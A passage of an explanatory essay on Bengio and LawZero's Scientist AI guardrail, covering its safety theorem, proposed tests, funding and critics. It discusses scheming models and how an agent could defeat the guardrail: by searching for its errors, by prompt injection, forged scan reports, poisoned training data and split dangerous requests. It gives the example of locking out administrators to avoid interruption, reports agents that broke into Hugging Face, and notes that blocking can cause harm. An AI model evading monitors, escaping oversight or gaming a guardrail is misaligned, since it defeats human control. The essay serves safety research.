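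This undermines any estimate that counts harmful errors one at a time. Specifying the chatbot's 10,000 errors separately would take about 66,000 bits, which corresponds to a probability of about 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The rule "report low risk whenever the reply makes the user more dependent" takes 512 bits as ordinary computer text. A capable predictor already has to represent risk and dependence to forecast how people behave, so a rule connecting the two might add far fewer bits. If it added 30 bits, and each bit halved its frequency, about one predictor in a billion would have the rule. A training factor of 1,000 would then give a bound of one in a million, which is still useful but far weaker than 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

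Proponents can also appeal to simplicity. A dangerous predictor needs nearly everything that an honest one needs, plus a rule for when to depart from honest answers. If the rule applies to questions used in training, it raises J. If it applies only to other questions, the network needs a way to distinguish them from training questions, which takes more bits to encode. The argument is strongest against elaborate deception and weaker where the dangerous predictor takes a shortcut, such as giving all unusual hazards the same low probability, because the shortcut may be simpler than the honest calculation.

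A similar dispute arose earlier over scheming, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined a counting argument that training is likely to produce schemers. According to this argument, many long-term goals would give a model a reason to perform well in training, but developers intend only a few goals. If training selects more or less blindly among models that perform well, it will therefore probably select a schemer. Carlsmith gave some weight to a loose version of this argument but did not treat it as decisive.

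Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks can't generalize. Far more functions fit the training data but fail on new data than succeed on both, yet trained networks often generalize. They concluded that we can learn little from counting possibilities unless we know how likely training is to select each one.

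The case for a small R treats dangerous predictors as the rare group instead, but the same reply applies. Suppose a network has fitted its training data and now faces 1,000 new yes-or-no questions. If every pattern of answers were equally likely, it would get them all right with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹. By that count, accurate predictors would be extremely unlikely too. For the argument to work, training must find accurate predictors despite their rarity and never find dangerous ones.

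This objection applies to the illustrations with enormous exponents, which come from treating errors as independent or directions as equally likely. It does not affect the theorem, because R refers to the networks that random weights actually produce and C to what training actually does. The appendix also has a term for uneven starting points. A better case would compare the simplest dangerous predictors with honest ones of similar error and show that training does not tend to prefer the dangerous ones.

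### Testing the premises

Nobody can compute R or C directly. Sampling random networks until some land in a low-loss band is also infeasible, as the 10⁻³⁰¹ chance of 1,000 correct answers suggests. Even with a supply of suitable networks, a researcher would need to examine about three million and find none dangerous to be 95% confident that fewer than one in a million are dangerous.

Bengio and colleagues propose a way to look for counterexamples instead. Researchers would train many networks from independent random weights and record which loss bands they occupy before and after training. Red teams (people who deliberately search for failures) would then look for dangerous predictors in narrow bands, especially those where training tends to end. Finding many in one band would count against the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it, because the red teams might have looked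 in the wrong places.

If a red team trains 50 networks to hide a hazard while keeping their error low, it proves that dangerous predictors exist in that error band, but the band could still contain 10⁹⁰ times as many safe ones. To estimate the dangerous share, the researchers have to know how likely their search was to reach each network. Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing methods that physicists use to estimate how many states a system has at each energy. They also mention stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to each training step so that the network keeps moving among low-error solutions instead of settling on one. Such a method still moves by small steps from where it starts, so it could miss an isolated group of dangerous networks.

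For C, they suggest taking networks with matching errors and checking whether gradients or other properties visible to the training program predict which networks are dangerous. If any of these properties is strongly predictive, that would be a warning that training could concentrate on the dangerous networks.

A more direct experiment would measure the chance that the theorem is meant to bound. Researchers could take a problem small enough that the exact posterior can be calculated, such as the causal graphs with five variables, define a harmful event, train several hundred predictors from different random starts, and count the dangerous ones. If none of 300 were dangerous, the rate would be below 1% with 95% confidence. This could not establish a rate of one in a million for a large system, but it would show whether dangerous errors cluster and whether they become more or less common as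 networks grow. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, a critical post, predicts that the design will suffer "the same kind of alignment failures as agentic AI". If so, repeated runs should produce such failures at a noticeable rate, at least once the problems are complex enough for deception to be useful.

None of the publications on LawZero's research page includes such a test, but one bears on a proposed remedy. Bengio and colleagues suggest that adding controlled noise might stop training from concentrating on dangerous predictors by accident, though they say its effect on C needs study. In the listed paper's experiments, language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could detect noise added to their internal activations and identify the affected sentence, often perfectly. If developers added noise to activations only during training, a network might detect from its absence that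 training was over, which is the information a hidden rule would need. Noise in the weight updates would not provide that cue in the same way.

Even if the bound is very small, an unlucky training run could still produce a dangerous predictor. *AI Safety* (2026), published two months after the theorem, treats the Scientist AI as a complement to independent verification and operational controls. Those checks could catch such a predictor, provided they do not rely on its own estimates of harm.

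## Using the predictor to check agents or to build them

LawZero first plans to use the predictor as a guardrail on AI agents that other companies have trained. It expects the predictor to analyse an agent's responses and history as well as its actions. Even if training goes well and the predictor is not dangerous, the theorems don't cover this use. Bengio and colleagues exclude hostile queries, human misuse and agents built on the predictor from their guarantee.

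### Small risks that add up

Even with a harmless agent, a guardrail that checks one release at a time can let a large risk build up. If it allows each release to raise the log-odds of some harm by 0.01, one release can raise a risk of 1 in a million to 1.01 in a million. If the increases add up, 1,000 such releases can raise the log-odds by 10, from −13.8 to −3.8, which is a risk of about 2%.

The guardrail would not detect this, because it compares releasing an answer with withholding it, and the effects of earlier releases are part of the background in both cases. After 500 releases, the background risk in this example is about 150 in a million, and the guardrail checks only whether the next answer would add much to that.

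Bengio and colleagues therefore have to assume that the ideal guardrail is safe over the whole deployment, meaning that a system using the exact posterior would keep the total rise in log-odds within the limit A. The limit on single releases doesn't ensure this, and they write that someone must check or assume it for each harm and each deployment.

Designers who know how many answers the system will release can divide A among those answers. With A at 1 and 1,000 releases, each may raise the log-odds by at most 0.001. If the background risk is 0.10%, the predictor then has to distinguish 0.1000% from 0.1001%, a difference far too small for forecasting tests to measure. The scaffold can instead keep a running total of the increases and stop when it reaches A. This leaves room for a few riskier answers, but a hostile user could deliberately push the total to A and stop the system from answering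 anyone else. Resetting the total every month would limit the disruption, but with A at 1, ten months would again allow a rise of 10. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice among these schemes to future work.

Dividing the budget also works only if the combined increase in risk is no larger than the sum of the separate increases, which isn't always true. Suppose a dangerous procedure has two halves, each nearly useless alone. Releasing either half raises the log-odds of harm by 0.005, but releasing both raises them by 5. The guardrail can catch the second half if the scaffold includes earlier queries in the guardrail's context, which the design allows but doesn't require. Even then, two people with separate accounts could get one half each.

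### An agent that searches for gaps

An untrusted agent makes the guardrail's errors matter more, because the agent chooses which actions to submit. If a guardrail passes one in 1,000 harmful actions, and its errors are independent, an agent that tries 1,000 harmful actions has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

| Harmful actions wrongly passed | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
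|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

The operator can reduce the number of attempts by shutting the agent down the first time the guardrail blocks something. A harmful action then gets through only if the agent's first harmful attempt passes, which has a probability of 0.1%. But if the guardrail also blocks 1% of harmless actions, this rule will shut down a well-behaved agent after 100 actions on average. The rule also fails against an agent that can predict the guardrail's decisions, because that agent can search privately for a harmful action that will pass and submit only that one.

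This kind of selection undermines the argument that dangerous predictors are rare. In the chatbot example, the predictor had to misjudge 10,000 replies, which has a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ if its errors are independent and occur at a rate of 1%. That calculation assumes one version of each reply. If the chatbot can draft 2,000 harmful versions of each, and the errors on them are also independent, it has a more than 99.99% chance of finding a version that passes at all 10,000 steps. The predictor's errors no longer need to form a pattern, because the chatbot selects the ones it can use. If we apply the definition of danger to this deployment, nearly every predictor with that error rate is dangerous, and R is close to 100%.

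Bengio accepts the general point. He told 80,000 Hours that a completely adversarial contest is "hopeless", because neural networks always make mistakes and an agent can look for them, much as people find prompts that get past a chatbot's restrictions. He thinks the risk is greatest when an agent trains by reinforcement learning and has data on what the guardrail has rejected. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 apparently wanted to learn how their scorer worked, and an agent rewarded for getting past a guardrail has the same reason to study the guardrail.

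If the predictor also estimated its own error, the guardrail could reject any action for which that estimate was high. This would close many gaps, but not those where the network shows no sign of its error, as in the lake example. An agent that searched long enough would tend to find these remaining gaps.

### False evidence and poisoned data

An agent, or someone who controls what it reads, may also try to mislead the guardrail. In a common attack on language models, an attacker hides an instruction in a web page or an email, and the model follows it as if the user had written it. Bengio and colleagues expect the Scientist AI to be partly resistant to this, because contextualization records untrusted text as something a source wrote. If a page contained an order to approve the next action, the predictor would receive it as a record of what the page says, and an accurate predictor would treat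 it as evidence of manipulation.

The predictor still has to rely on evidence that someone may have faked. Suppose an agent tries to install a program that has a 10% chance of being malicious, and it submits a clean report from a security scan. A genuine scan gives a clean report for 95% of safe programs and 5% of malicious ones. If the report is genuine, the risk falls to about 0.6%, and a guardrail with a 1% limit allows the installation. If the agent would forge a clean report for any malicious program, the risk stays at about 10%. The guardrail's decision therefore depends on whether the predictor accounts for possible forgery. Contextualization helps by recording who supplied the report, but it doesn't protect against inputs whose odd wording triggers an error in the network.

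Attackers can also plant false claims in the training data. Most of these would enter as communication acts, which should carry little weight if the predictor infers that they share a source, as with the copied press release. Records labelled as facts are more vulnerable. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that engineers would choose the wording for each database rather than each statement, so one compromised database could introduce many false statements as certain facts. He expects a small percentage of errors to make little difference. That is reasonable for random errors, but an attacker would place errors where they do the most damage. He also suggested a separate wording for scientific observations, which would let the predictor doubt a reading because an instrument may be noisy or an experimenter may have cheated.

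Bengio and colleagues do not claim to rule out attacks on the training data as a whole or on the contextualization software. Their argument requires that no adversary has curated the dataset.

### When blocking an action causes harm

The guardrail treats doing nothing as the safe choice. This suits a system that answers questions, but not one that runs a hospital ventilator. In the earlier example of the dam, the guardrail allowed the gate to open because this clearly lowered the odds of a flood. But when the predictor is unsure, the guardrail can block an action that would probably help. Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of serious injury if the ventilator's setting stays the same. The predictor estimates a 15% chance with a new setting, but it could be wrong by 10 percentage points either way. A guardrail that uses the highest estimate will block the change, because the risk could be as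 high as 25%. If the estimates are right on average, blocking such changes will lead to five more serious injuries per hundred patients.

Stopping halfway can also be worse than finishing or never starting. An agent moving a hospital's records to a new system may already have closed the old one when the guardrail blocks its next step, leaving doctors without records. Bengio and colleagues say that the threshold needs separate analysis when abstaining carries risk, and that an agent needs a conservative default policy to fall back on. Engineers would have to design that default for each setting and check it at every stage of a task, since the safest response may change partway through.

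### How capable the guardrail has to be

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that an agent could defeat a monitor less intelligent than itself, but also that a guardrail needs less computing power than an agent because it specializes in predicting harm. Both claims can be true if recognizing a harm is easier than planning it. Noticing that an agent is emailing a password file to a stranger takes little skill, but judging an agent's change to a large program takes more, because the guardrail has to work out what the program will do, and the agent may be the better programmer.

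A weaker guardrail can remain safe by blocking whatever it can't assess, but it will then interrupt many long jobs. If it can assess 90% of an agent's steps, a 50-step job runs without interruption only 0.5% of the time.

Companies can avoid the gap by having a leading model monitor other copies of itself. Wiblin said on the podcast that Anthropic had chosen this arrangement for its Mythos model because no other model was as good at the job. Bengio objected that nobody can trust a monitor that may have hidden goals, and compared it to a prison guard who can be corrupted. Wiblin added that a Scientist AI could be useful even if less intelligent, because its different training would make it an independent check. If a company's monitor and the predictor each miss 1% of harmful actions, and their misses are independent, one in 10,000 gets past both. If they miss the same actions, the second check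 adds nothing. An early guardrail that LawZero fine-tunes from an existing language model may share many of that model's blind spots, so researchers should measure how often the guardrail and the company's monitor fail together.

### Building an agent from the predictor

A guardrail only blocks actions, but most customers want a system that can act. The next stage of Bengio's programme is an agentic Scientist AI with the same kind of guarantee. He conceded on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he could have communicated this better, since his talks had focused on a predictor without goals.

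In the simplest version, a scaffold uses the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal, then takes the action with the highest probability. Suppose a laboratory wants a simulation to finish by Friday. Leaving it to run has a 90% chance of success, and renting a second computer has a 94% chance. Locking the other administrators out of the machine, so that nobody can interrupt the simulation, has a 97% chance. The predictor has no goals and all three figures are honest, but the scaffold will lock out the administrators. Avoiding interruption helps with almost any goal, so an accurate predictor will give such plans high chances of success.

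The designers can prevent this by counting the lockout as harm. The harmful events that Bengio and colleagues discuss include escape from human oversight, in which the system reduces people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down. If the scaffold also has to keep the probability of that event low, it will rent the second computer.

Even with a good definition of harm, a scaffold that searches through many plans will tend to find those whose risk the predictor underestimates. Suppose the limit is 5%, the scaffold considers 100 plans that each carry an actual risk of 7%, and the predictor's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Each plan has a 2.3% chance of getting an estimate below 5%, so the chance that at least one passes is 90%. Lowering the limit to 3% cuts this to about 0.3%, but it also blocks 84% of acceptable plans with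 an actual risk of 4%.

Bengio's extension is meant to control this problem during training. A single neural network would contain a policy, which assigns probabilities to actions, and a guardrail, which estimates harm. He argues that training them together lets developers keep the policy from optimizing too hard where the guardrail is uncertain. The network would learn from records of what people and other agents did and what happened next, not from rewards for its own actions. Bengio compares this to model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns how its environment works and uses that knowledge to plan.

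He claims that the mathematics used for the predictor then also applies to the agent. The agent would have an exponentially small probability of achieving a "challenging and harmful" goal, by which he means one that a network with random weights could reach only by extraordinary luck. Training starts from such a network and, he says, penalizes the departures from the Bayesian answer that a harmful plan would require. The method also adds noise to the training updates.

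Some of this plausibly carries over to agents. If the data are fixed and the goal arrives with the user's request, nothing in training rewards the network for having a goal of its own. But the argument that harmful behaviour is rare is harder to make for an agent. Nothing in the predictor's training favours the errors that lead to harm, whereas an agent has to become good at achieving goals, and harmful methods often work. For example, locking out the administrators makes the simulation more likely to finish. Training that improves the agent's plans may therefore also move it toward harmful ones, and only the harm estimates counteract this. Showing that the training factor C stays small would require a new argument. The difficulty of a goal doesn't distinguish harmful behaviour from useful behaviour, because a network with random weights can't do anything useful either.

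The published theorem does not resolve these questions. In July 2026, LawZero described agentic extensions as current research, and Bengio and colleagues listed safety cases for agentic scaffolds as future work. Their guarantee covers a single predictor, and they have not established whether it holds when several predictors interact. The interview describes the result for agents in words, without defining the policy's exact target or how to measure its distance from that target. The extension to agents remains unverified until other researchers can check those definitions.

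The word "non-agentic" still describes the predictor, but not the systems people would build with it. Even a guardrail chooses whether to release an answer based on the consequences, and Bengio said installing one already means "entering the agentic world". A policy that picks actions to achieve a user's goal is clearly an agent. The more modest hope is that the agent would have only goals that a person wrote down and can inspect.

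Agents of this kind could help answer the complaint that a predictor learns slowly because it can't experiment. Bengio suggests choosing experiments by information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty. Suppose two theories are equally likely, so there is one bit of uncertainty. A trial with a 95% chance of a positive result under one theory and 5% under the other removes 0.71 bits on average, while a trial with chances of 60% and 40% removes only 0.03. The scaffold would run the first trial if it passed the guardrail's safety check.

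### Misuse and the return of agentic risks

People can misuse an honest predictor, and a theorem about training can't prevent it. If a user asks how to build a bomb, the guardrail should withhold the answer as too risky. But the guardrail's rule is code outside the network, and anyone who steals or controls the predictor can delete it. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a person who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail or tell an agent to fend for itself, which would be as dangerous as losing control by accident.

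The system's legitimate owners also decide what counts as harm. The theorem applies to any event they name, so a government could name its own defeat in an election, and an accurate guardrail would then block answers that made the defeat more likely. Bengio thinks a small group using AI to seize power is probably a greater danger than loss of control, partly because he now sees a technical way to avoid loss of control. He proposes a treaty under which countries would develop advanced AI safely, refrain from using it to dominate others and share its benefits. Wiblin objected that member countries might still oppress other countries or their own citizens. Bengio would begin with democracies that commit to a clear mission, and he wants more research on ways for rival states to verify each other's compliance.

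Critics can argue that success would bring back the problems the design was supposed to remove. If LawZero produces an excellent predictor, other companies will want agents based on it, and they already have the tools to build them with reinforcement learning. The Qwen-AgentWorld experiment suggests that training a model to predict gives such agents a head start. Bengio replies that companies would choose a safe method if it were also competitive. This may be true once his agent exists, but he expects to finish the guardrail first and says the agent may take "more years than months". Until then, the quickest way to turn a good predictor into an agent would be unsafe. LawZero could reduce this risk by keeping the predictor's weights secure and offering only the guardrail as a service, although outside researchers would then find the predictor harder to test.

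### Money, staff and prototypes

After its launch, LawZero added only modestly to its first US$30 million, reaching a total of more than US$35 million according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. On 16 September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a commitment of up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*, a Polish news report, gives the shares as C$150 million from Canada and €100 million (more than C$160 million) from Germany.

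The money will help pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada, which LawZero will set up with the firms Hypertec and 5C. In February, Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* that LawZero wanted to grow to more than 200 staff.

Bengio thinks hundreds of millions of dollars would be enough for a proof of concept, but says that training a full-scale model from scratch would cost billions. He described two kinds of experiment to 80,000 Hours. In one, LawZero would train a small model from scratch, with fewer than 10 billion weights, and compare it with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data. In the other, it would fine-tune a larger existing model and track deception as training continued. The first would test the method more cleanly, but the second would produce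 a more capable guardrail sooner.

Early work has exposed a difficulty with the second. LawZero found that most of the open models it tried did worse on standard tests after a little fine-tuning on any data. Bengio suspects that their developers had fitted them too closely to those tests. If so, a lower score after Scientist AI training could mean either that the model had become less capable or that its original score overstated its ability. Comparing it with a control model given the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning would help show which.

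His short-term plan was to release the contextualization software, then a guardrail that would be either small or fine-tuned, and to demonstrate the approach with one or two years of engineering. LawZero's research page reports no trained predictor, so outsiders have little basis for judging the timetable.

### Cost, competition and time

Bengio expects training a Scientist AI to cost about as much as training a current model of the same size, since only the objective and the preparation of the data would change. This is a reasonable starting estimate, but those changes could be expensive because software has to rewrite an enormous amount of text and the Explainer has to propose latent statements during training. Nobody can say how much computation the losses that make up J will take until someone specifies them.

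Training a guardrail as large as the agent would also roughly double a company's training bill, as Wiblin suggested and Bengio agreed. Each check needs at least two predictions, one for acting and one for abstaining. If the guardrail checks for five kinds of harm and averages over ten sets of explanations, a single action requires 100 predictions. A bank might pay for that many before making a large transfer, but few people would pay for them on every line of an email.

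Bengio thinks the Scientist AI might be more capable than current models, because it would learn causes, which stay the same when circumstances change, and would have to break its reasoning into statements that the predictor can evaluate. Wiblin doubted this, because if it were true, companies would already be investing in the idea. Bengio answered that companies didn't understand the proposal, since he had not yet published the mathematics, and that competition kept them focused on small improvements to their current methods. The first explanation has been weaker since the paper came out in July 2026. The second may still hold, but a head-to-head test of small models would be more convincing than either explanation.

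Wiblin also worried that the work would come too late, and that the leading companies might ignore even good results. He described a case for concentrating on current methods, in which fixing the worst practices might cut the risk of disaster from 50% to 10%, while eliminating the remaining risk would gain only another 10 percentage points. Bengio replied that society can afford to pursue both approaches and should not rely on one. His reply holds even if LawZero is likely to fail. If its method had a 10% chance of arriving in time and would then cut a remaining risk of 10% to 1%, the expected gain would be 0.9 percentage points, which is a lot for a project that costs a small fraction of what the companies spend.

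Because time is short, Bengio wants a plan that can help whenever it is needed. The early guardrail would reduce some risks while stronger versions are being developed. He expects early demand in fields where mistakes have serious consequences and customers would accept some loss of capability. He also hopes that a coalition of countries will fund a full-scale version, and that governments will find it easier to demand proof of safety once a safe and competitive system exists.

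None of this guarantees enough time, and Bengio is also asking for more. In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, published in November 2026, he calls for companies, governments and the laboratories' employees to stop developing ever more capable systems. He is especially worried about companies using untrusted AI to design its successors, because it could plant flaws that help later systems escape control. An early guardrail might catch some of these flaws, but it might also make companies more willing to let untrusted AI do the design work. If they relied on the guardrail more than its accuracy justified, they could have less time than before.
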